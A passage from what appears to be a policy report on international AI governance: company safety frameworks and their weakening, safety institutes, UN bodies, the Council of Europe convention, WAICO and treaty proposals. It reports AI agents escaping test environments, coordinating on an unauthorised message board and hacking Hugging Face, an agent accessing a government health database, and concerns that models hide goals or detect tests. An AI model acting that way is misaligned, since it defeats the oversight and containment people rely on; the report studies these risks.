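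Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted their frameworks before the Seoul summit, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, so the summit can have prompted at most nine of the twelve. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed and have published no framework, which suggests that signing put some pressure on companies. But the companies that signed were probably more willing to publish in the first place.

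### What the frameworks contain

A typical framework is a set of if-then rules. The company names two to four severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system. For each risk, it describes a dangerous capability, how it will test models for that capability, and what it will do if a model has it. Meta, for example, describes a model that could break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. Naver promises to test its models every three months, or when their performance rises sixfold. If a model crosses a threshold, the company may tighten security, restrict the model's use, or hold it back.

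*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI, is the most detailed study of these documents. It scores all twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it divides responsibility for them. Firm promises earned higher scores than phrases like "may consider". Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%.

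Some of the lowest scores were for matters central to the Seoul commitments. Companies had promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. Companies had also promised not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't reduce, but under most frameworks a pause is at the company's discretion and executives make the final decision. Measures against loss of control had a median score of 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

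Stelling and colleagues chose a deliberately demanding standard, and much of what they looked for, such as a dedicated risk officer, is not in the Seoul text. A score of 18% therefore does not mean that a company kept 18% of its Seoul promises. Existing practice is a fairer comparison. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot by copying their competitors. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

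The scores also measure only what companies wrote. It is much harder to find out whether companies follow their own frameworks. By May 2025 Anthropic and G42 were the most notable companies to have promised outside reviews of their compliance. Anthropic limited its reviews to whether it had followed the right procedures, so a reviewer could confirm that it had carried out a test without judging whether the test was any good. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, but relies on the company's own survey answers. It lists the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress, two years after Seoul.

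An earlier set of pledges had the same weakness. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the promises that 16 companies made to the Biden administration from 2023. It scored each company on 30 yes-or-no questions, using public evidence that the company had done what it promised. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of these zeros may be unfair, since a company might have good security and sensibly keep quiet about it. But the White House had set up no way to monitor the promises, so outsiders could not tell which of these companies had kept them.

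### How companies rewrote their promises

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, with specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July it released a new model, Grok 4, without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results. The draft had promised to share such results. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4's hacking abilities exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The final version, which xAI published in August, no longer had those thresholds. It also replaced a commitment to let outside experts test the company's safeguards with a statement that xAI "may" give them access to some unredacted documents. xAI could argue that a draft did not bind it, but the draft was what it had to show when the Seoul deadline arrived.

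Google DeepMind made its framework vaguer too. One threshold had covered AI that could speed up AI research to, for example, twice its 2020 to 2024 rate. The new version refers only to "historical rates", which makes it harder to show that a model has passed the threshold. The company also allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. But it also extended the framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company.

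Anthropic made the most important change in February 2026, when it removed its promise to pause unilaterally. It published a long explanation, which is all the Seoul commitments require of a company that changes its approach. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a critical study of AI governance, criticizes Anthropic for consulting no safety researchers or government bodies first. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

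The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. The institute has a stake in the question because it campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but it left the grading of companies to a panel of seven outside experts. The panel assessed nine companies on 37 indicators and gave none of them more than a C+ overall.

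The companies have a reasonable argument for these conditions, since a developer that stops alone may lose the lead to a less careful one. But if every company bases its standards on its competitors', one company that lowers its standards lets all the others do the same. The Seoul text makes no exception for competition, so a company that will stop only if its rivals do has gone back on what it promised there. Its pledge now depends on the kind of joint agreement that nobody has concluded.

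Companies often don't tell readers what they have changed in their frameworks. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions and found that three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In their published explanations, companies failed to identify 64% of the material changes by a strict standard, or 30% if a general mention of the kind of commitment counts, even without an explanation of how it changed. On the strict standard, they left out 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings.

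These figures are tentative because no second person coded the changes independently. An AI system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed about a third of the rows individually. Repeated runs gave similar results, but they used the same model and could have repeated its mistakes. Still, the overall pattern agrees with what Stelling and colleagues found by hand for xAI and Google DeepMind.

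### The missing thresholds

At Seoul, ministers agreed to work on common risk thresholds. Governments didn't produce them, and neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains any, so each company still decides for itself which risks are intolerable.

In the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (late 2026), a panel of researchers from China and Britain was still asking developers to set capability thresholds in advance for dangers that would be hard to reverse. The panel also wanted countries to coordinate their model tests so that the results were comparable. China did not endorse the ministers' statement at Seoul. The conference is based in Beijing, and the recommendation suggests that some Chinese experts are open to thresholds, although it does not commit the Chinese government.

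The same researchers assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to August 2026. Most had set up the necessary institutions but were weaker at testing models and checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

### The safety institutes and their network

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. At Bletchley, several companies agreed to let it test their models before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Politico reported in April 2024 that many had not yet given it access to their most advanced models. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said that companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common testing rules. The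 British institute has since published Inspect, a free tool for testing models. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, which observers took as a sign that it would not cover subjects such as bias and free speech.

The American institute has changed much more. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 within the federal standards agency, and its budget the following spring was only $10 million. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still evaluates models for national security, but its new tasks include promoting American AI and resisting foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome. In October 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name followed a presidential order, which Leong (2026) reported in *Trump Order Renames AI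 To Super Intelligence*, along with a voluntary framework for technology companies.

Neither institute's summit mandate gave it the power to stop a release, though the US government has shown that it can do so by other means. In June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. The department used export controls, and the summit agreements played no part. In Europe, the AI Office can demand documents, test models and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover, but these powers come from the EU's AI Act.

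The Seoul summit also led to an international network of institutes. Its founding members were the EU and ten countries, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore. Kenya joined later, and China is not a member. Some members set up their own institutes only after the summit: Canada and South Korea in November 2024, France in January 2025 and Australia in November 2025.

In July 2025 the network ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It focused on leaks of sensitive information and on cybersecurity. The purpose was to improve the tests, not to decide whether a particular model was safe enough to release.

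This work is modest, but pacing would depend on it. If two institutes run the same test and get different results, their governments can't agree on whether a model has crossed a limit. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name describes the joint exercise quite well and omits the word "safety", which the American institute had already removed from its own name.

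### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley has become a regular publication. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and 96 experts contributed to the first full edition. Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide the content. An interim version came out for the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit.

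The 2025 International AI Safety Report concluded that AI capabilities had grown rapidly and that future progress could be anything from slow to extremely fast. It divided the risks into malicious use, technical failures and wider effects on society. It also described an "evidence dilemma" for governments: measures taken before the evidence of a danger is clear may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for clear evidence may leave it too late to protect anyone. Supporters of pacing could use this dilemma to justify early action, but it is also a reason to avoid rules based on guesses.

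An update in October 2025 covered new evidence that advanced models are hard to monitor and control. The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), appeared on 3 February 2026. It warned that tests before release had become less reliable because models could more often distinguish a test from real use. It also cited the studies by Wang and by Stelling, so governments now receive evidence about broken promises in a report they commissioned. The United States declined to support this edition.

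It is hard to trace any government decision to the report. Soon after each full edition came out, governments endorsed a summit text that named no frontier risks. The report may have had more influence at the United Nations, which now has a scientific panel on AI co-chaired by Bengio. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel described almost the same dilemma about evidence as the report in July 2026. But Bengio also leads the report, so the similarity doesn't show that governments took up the idea.

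### Useful institutions or good publicity?

Defenders of the summits see them as the start of a longer process. *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes Bletchley as the beginning of an "iterative process of consensus-building", which led to the institutes, the scientific report and the Seoul commitments within months. Voluntary promises can also test rules before they become compulsory. Wang and colleagues criticize how the White House pledges worked, but accept that such promises let companies experiment and can apply across jurisdictions more easily than a law.

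Critics reply that a promise without monitoring can make a company look responsible when it hasn't changed anything. Competition then weakens the promise, because a competitor can save money by skipping safety work. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates voluntary commitments as failing on four of its six measures of good governance and strained on the other two. It doesn't rate the EU's AI Act as failing on any of the six.

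The criticism that the summits replaced regulation is harder to support. The EU regulated AI anyway. The British government has been reluctant to legislate, but mainly because it feared that laws would slow growth and soon be out of date. In the United States, President Trump revoked his predecessor's federal safety requirements, and he would probably have done so whatever companies had promised in Seoul.

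Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments at the time, but said in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Some of those measures now exist, and they use the frameworks that companies first wrote voluntarily. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. The EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to keep one and to send every update to the AI Office. These requirements are the best evidence that the summits achieved something lasting, because legislators had an existing kind of document to work with.

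Under these laws, however, a company that expects to break its own framework can often rewrite it first. California requires the company to explain a material change within 30 days, but not to list every commitment it altered. Zhu proposes making such a list compulsory. Anthropic already goes some way towards this by publishing marked-up copies of its revisions, which shows that such disclosure is practical.

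## The United Nations, the Council of Europe and other standing bodies

Governments also work on AI between the summits, mainly through the United Nations, the Council of Europe, a new organisation based in Shanghai, the G7 and a series of conferences on military AI. None of these bodies limits the pace of frontier development. Most of their work concerns access to AI, human rights or the exchange of information. States would need somewhere to negotiate a pacing agreement and evidence they all accepted, and some of these bodies might provide one or the other.

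### The UN's scientific panel

The UN has a scientific panel on AI and an annual conference called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly set both mandates in a resolution of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. It adopted the resolution without a vote, so neither the United States nor China had to record a position. The resolution carries out part of the Global Digital Compact, a broad 2024 agreement on technology, and limits both bodies to non-military AI.

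The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government delegates. The UN Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, so American and Chinese experts can't dominate the panel even though most leading AI companies are in those countries.

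The panel publishes an annual summary report and shorter briefs on particular topics. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", much like those of the UN's climate panel. The members can therefore report that AI is becoming harder to control, but cannot recommend that states slow its development.

The consensus of 2025 ended in February 2026, when the Assembly voted 117 to two to approve the panel's 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and China voted in favour. The American delegation argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate.

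The members wrote their preliminary report in three months and released it on 1 July 2026. It covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on jobs, security, human rights and children. It found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle is doubling every four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). Over two years, the slower rate would mean about an elevenfold increase and the faster rate a 64-fold increase. Bengio, one of the co-chairs, said in a press release quoted by Xinhua that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, warned that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits".

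Critics have questioned the panel's neutrality. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the report defines AI without mentioning the people who design and train it. He worries that policies based on this definition will overlook the companies responsible. Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments ignore any panel that pays no attention to politics, but that bending to politics damages its scientific credibility.

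The panel's first brief, released on 21 September 2026, is more relevant to pacing than the report. It examines an incident that July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts how the agents then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Bengio on researchers' long-standing warning that people could lose control of an AI system that has the wrong goal, is capable enough to act on it, and operates where nothing stops it. All three conditions were present in this incident, in a real system.

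The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they did not treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety. They thought OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, which a company can fix, but they were more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they are doing. They wrote that this was "not only a question of speed", because future agents may understand today's safeguards and plan around them. Supporters of pacing can accept this, since they want the extra time to find better safeguards. If the members are right, though, a delay is of little use unless researchers find methods that still work on more capable agents.

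### The first Global Dialogue, in Geneva

The Dialogue is a forum for discussion. The General Assembly limited it to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and asked its two co-chairs to summarize each meeting. Its stated purpose is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close the digital divides between and within countries. Safe AI systems are one of its seven subjects, which also include human rights, open-source software and the shortage of computing power in poorer countries.

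The first meeting took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. Attendance figures vary. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives over 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries. Secretary-General António Guterres told participants that any future agreement must put safety first, especially the safety of children, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

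The main product is an 18-page summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, which they released on 8 September. The page on it from the UN's technology office, UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

1. AI has great promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build their own capacity.
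2. Countries remain deeply unequal in computing power, data and skills, and need investment and cooperation to close the gaps.
3. Developers and governments must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a good place to bring them together.

None of these four points concerns frontier models or the speed of their development, so a government could accept them all and still oppose any form of pacing. The co-chairs noted that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

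EJIL: Talk! found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay all stressed human rights, while the statements of Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention them. Delegations also had few suggestions about which forum could keep AI development from threatening peace or security. They came closest to agreement on wider access to the technology.

Civil society groups asked for red lines in the summary, including bans on biometric mass surveillance, on AI applications that use lethal force and on AI that adds to chemical, biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. The four areas of convergence include no prohibitions. Campaigners had launched a broader call for red lines at the UN the previous September.

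The next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, must hold talks between governments to reach "common understandings on priority areas". These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The Center's earlier post, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), identified the basic difficulty, which is that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but tends to reduce any agreement to what the least willing participant will accept.

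### The United States and China at the UN

The United States has consistently opposed the UN's role. It alone pushed back when leaders launched the Dialogue in New York in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In New Delhi the following February, he repeated that the administration "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He spoke on the last day of a summit whose declaration the United States then endorsed. The administration will evidently accept a declaration of voluntary measures, but not a permanent body that might acquire authority over AI.

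China supports a central role for the UN. At the 2025 launch it sided with developing countries and warned against AI governance becoming "a game of the club of wealthy nations". Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke at the Dialogue on "Bridging AI Divides", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). China risks little by this support because neither UN body can restrict a Chinese developer. Its votes and speeches therefore don't show whether it would accept a limit on its own companies.

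France and the United States took opposite positions again on 23 September 2026, in the Security Council. France, which held the presidency, had called the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. It argued that the subject belonged there because AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

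The Security Council is the only UN body that could impose AI limits on states that had not agreed to them. Its resolutions can bind every UN member, and it can back them with sanctions. But the United States and China each have a veto, as do Britain, France and Russia. The Council therefore can't substitute for an agreement between Washington and Beijing, though it might one day enforce such an agreement on other countries.

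### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is the first binding international treaty on AI. The members negotiated it with the EU and eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel but not China.

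States that join must make sure that activities throughout the lifecycle of AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must apply principles including transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. People whose rights an AI system has seriously affected must be able to get information about it and challenge decisions based on it. Governments must also have a continuing process for identifying, assessing and reducing risks, and as part of it must consider whether to impose a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI.

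That last duty covers uses of AI, not the development of more capable models. A state might decide to prohibit real-time facial recognition in public places, for instance, but it could also consider a ban, conclude that none is necessary and still comply. At most, the convention could lead individual states to adopt red lines.

The convention's treatment of private companies was the main compromise in the negotiations. Its duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, each state must "address" the risks, either by applying the convention's principles directly to companies or by declaring that it will take other appropriate measures. A state with strict AI laws and a state that relies mostly on voluntary commitments could therefore both join. This made the convention acceptable to more governments, but other parties can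 infer little from a state's membership about what a frontier developer there must do.

Three exclusions matter even more for pacing:

- **National security.** A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law.
- **Defence.** Matters of national defence are outside the convention altogether.
- **Research.** The convention does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

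The research exclusion covers most of what a pacing agreement would regulate. The convention would normally not apply if a company trained a model with ten times as much computing power as any before it, kept the model on its own servers, and used it there to help build the next one. But the exception for testing might matter more than its drafters expected. If agents under test broke into outside systems that hold people's health data, a government could reasonably argue that the test interfered with the right to privacy. The state would then have to address the danger to people's rights, but it could do so by requiring better containment, without slowing development.

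The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the EU signed that day, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine were among those that signed in 2025. The convention takes effect roughly three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. No signatory ratified it in its first year. The Biden administration signed for the United States, but its successor rejects global governance of AI and is unlikely to ratify the convention.

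Enforcement is mild. Parties report on their progress to a conference of the parties and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Any party can leave on about three months' notice, slightly less than the four months Finke recommends for an agreement on frontier AI.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025 China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at its annual AI conference in Shanghai, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation to promote cooperation. Most of the plan's 13 points are about spreading AI through computing infrastructure, open-source models, shared data, common standards and help for developing countries. A section on safety calls for risk assessment, testing and information sharing between states about threats, but the plan sets no limit on training or capabilities.

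A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, with Guterres present. Twelve of the signatories were Asian and ten were African, and the others included Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Fudan University (2026) reported that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed two weeks later.

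WAICO had 38 founding members by 9 November, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a report on a foreign ministry press conference. The United States is not one of them. China's legislature had approved the agreement three days earlier, in the session described in Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), making China the first member to ratify. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards policy, reported after the signing in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that WAICO had yet to settle its leadership and governance.

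Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that the founding agreement gives WAICO the broad aim of making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". China's foreign ministry spokesman said its priorities are practical cooperation and building capacity in developing countries. Many of these countries want computing power and training more than rules, and China is offering to help them. WAICO also gives China an institution on its own soil in which the United States has no vote.

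WAICO could still help pace AI development if China ever wanted a limit. An agreement between only the United States and China would leave companies free to train large models in other countries, and several WAICO members, such as Brazil and Indonesia, are big enough to host the data centres. China could use the organisation to bring them into the agreement, though nothing in its stated plans suggests this.

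### The G7 and military AI

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. That October it issued a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists eleven actions, such as testing models before and after release, reporting their limitations and protecting them from theft.

In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, launched a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a standard questionnaire about how they identify risks, manage security, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first reports came out that April, and about 20 organisations took part in the first round. Unlike the Seoul frameworks, the reports share a format, so readers can compare companies' answers to the same question. But nobody audits the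 answers, and the code does not oblige a company to stop when it finds a severe risk.

Military AI has its own series of summits, called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, where both the United States and China endorsed a general call for responsible use. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", which included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present supported the final document, but the United States and China did not.

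The texts are non-binding and deal with how armed forces use AI, for example in choosing targets or advising commanders. A government could follow all of them while its military funded a training run of any size. REAIM has also lost support as its documents have become more specific, which is a discouraging precedent for plans to start with a declaration and move gradually to firm limits.

### Overlaps and gaps

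| Track | Legal force | United States | China | Does it cover models before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Dialogue | None | Voted against the panel's members | Supports both | The panel can study them |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding on states that ratify it | Signed | Outside | Only if testing could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| WAICO | A treaty founds it, with no known limits on AI | Outside | Founder and host | No known rules |
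| Hiroshima process | None | Member of the G7 | Outside | Companies report on their own tests |
| REAIM | None | Endorsed two of three texts | Endorsed one of three texts | No |

Many of these efforts overlap. The UN and the summits each have a scientific assessment led by Bengio. The companies that publish safety frameworks under the Seoul commitments describe much the same practices to the OECD. The Dialogue, WAICO and the New Delhi summit all promise to spread skills and computing power to poorer countries. After the Geneva meeting, the UN also launched an AI for Good Global Commission of more than 40 members, which Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* calls "a new leaders' club".

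Some duplication is useful, because one forum can continue when another stalls, and a second group of scientists can catch the first group's mistakes. But small countries can't send experts to every meeting, and having several forums lets powerful countries choose the one with the weakest requirements.

None of these tracks has a rule that applies to models based on their capability or the computing power used to train them, or inspectors who could check compliance with one. The largest gap is the lack of coverage of state security agencies. The UN bodies are not allowed to consider military AI, the Council of Europe's convention exempts defence and national security, and REAIM covers the use of AI but not its development. If states slowed their companies under rules with the same exemptions, they could continue the work in military laboratories, and their rivals would have to assume that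 they were doing so.

None of these bodies has binding AI duties that both the United States and China accept. The two countries recently reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, but they made it directly with each other, outside these bodies.

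## Treaties and red lines proposed by researchers

Researchers and campaigners have drafted rules for frontier AI, but governments have so far neither negotiated such rules nor adopted any of the proposals. The mildest proposals would forbid a few uses of AI, and the strictest would stop frontier development everywhere, perhaps for decades. The more detailed ones mostly limit computing power, because inspectors can count chips but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do.

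### Bans on dangerous uses and on superintelligence

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), launched at the UN that September, urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to back them with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a nonprofit, and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety led the effort. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 recipients of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers.

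Some signatories work for the companies that the red lines would bind, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Leading Chinese academics such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan also signed. Z.ai signed as a company, although it had not kept its Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, which suggests that a developer risks little by signing.

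The organisers don't endorse any particular red line and want scientists and diplomats to work out the wording together. Some of their examples concern uses of AI, such as letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons, killing people without meaningful human control, or scoring citizens on their behaviour. Others concern what the systems themselves do, such as prohibiting the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

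A ban on certain uses of AI leaves labs free to train whatever they like, but a ban on a capability could slow them down. For example, if states outlawed AI systems that can copy themselves onto other computers, a developer might have to hold back a new model until it had shown that the model couldn't do this.

The organisers argue that red lines are the least that rival states can agree on, since no government wants a disaster that crosses its borders. They point out that the United States and China already agree that AI should not control nuclear weapons, and that all 193 members of UNESCO have adopted a text against social scoring and mass surveillance. Neither agreement is a binding treaty, and no inspectors check compliance. Scientists made a similar appeal in March 2024 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. Their *Consensus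 Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls for national regulation and international cooperation to enforce such limits.

By early December 2026, governments had not concluded the agreement that the campaigners wanted by the end of the year.

The Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement on superintelligence in October 2025, a month after the red-lines call. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another leading AI scientist, signed it, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Prince Harry.

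The statement's brevity helped it attract people who agree on little else, but the statement leaves out who would enforce the prohibition and which work it would cover. To prevent a company from building a superintelligent system, a government has to stop or control some earlier step, because a ban imposed once the system exists would be too late. The other proposals are largely about which step to choose.

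### A treaty that allows development until inspectors object

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a "conditional" treaty, under which companies could keep building more capable models as long as public inspectors were satisfied. It would work roughly as follows:

1. A developer starts a training run above a compute threshold, and its cloud provider reports how much computing power it uses.
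2. AI safety institutes test the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers.
3. Accredited private auditors check the company's security and its handling of risk.
4. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, the government responsible for the developer makes sure that it pauses.

The treaty would ideally cover civilian models and also military ones, which existing AI agreements leave out, and it would need both the United States and China to join. Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes set the compute threshold. In the proposals they reviewed, regulation begins anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. They reject the exemption, found in several of those proposals, that would let an international laboratory train models nobody else may build. They set no end date for the treaty.

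The proposal therefore depends on the tests, which are not good enough yet. A small change in a question's wording can change the result, and testers can't anticipate every way in which a model might cause harm. The British institute has acknowledged that its tests can't certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues would require the developer to convince the institutes that the risk was acceptable. Depending on how strict an institute was, it might then stop nearly every frontier model or none.

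States would also have to trust each other's institutes. For security reasons, an institute might get deep access only to models developed in its own country, so China would have to accept American evaluations of American models, and vice versa. This has become harder since the proposal came out in March 2025, because the American institute now also has to promote American AI.

Scholefield and colleagues concede that the public and politicians may have to see the danger differently before a treaty is possible, and that people may not react until AI has caused concrete harm. They therefore want companies to report such incidents. They also favour incentives for countries that join, and think trade advantages and a share in the benefits of AI are the most promising.

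### An atomic energy agency for AI

Belfield (2024), a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes four institutions that governments could build gradually, modeled on those that govern nuclear power, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He wants to make frontier development safer without holding it back more than necessary.

Countries would start with national regulators. Companies would notify these regulators before training a model with more than about 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold that would rise over time, and might eventually need their approval. An International AI Agency would then make the national rules consistent and check that countries applied them. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it would also promote the technology it oversaw and help poorer countries use it.

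Belfield's third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, would enforce the rules. Its members would sell large numbers of advanced AI chips only to countries that met the new agency's standards, just as members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may export nuclear material only to states that accept the IAEA's safeguards. A country couldn't avoid this for long by stockpiling chips, because they go out of date within a few years. The agreement would affect few other chip buyers, since only about one chip in 400,000 is an advanced AI chip.

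Finally, the United States and its allies could carry out the largest training runs together, in partnership with companies. Belfield thinks such a project would be more secure and legitimate than a race between technology firms or between states. The project would begin with a pilot and later absorb other frontier projects.

He expects China to stay out of the agency, at least at first, because of its rivalry with Washington, American fears of espionage and China's objections to chip export controls. His plan therefore relies on keeping advanced chips away from China. He cites assessments that smuggling is limited and that China is years or even decades from making comparable chips.

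Scher and colleagues are less reassuring, estimating that between 100,000 and a million H100s have probably been smuggled into China. At the chip speeds they assume, even 100,000 H100s working together could perform 10²⁶ operations in under two weeks. Chinese companies have also stayed about seven months behind the American frontier despite the controls. Belfield's institutions might improve safety among the allies, but they couldn't slow the frontier for much longer than Chinese companies needed to catch up.

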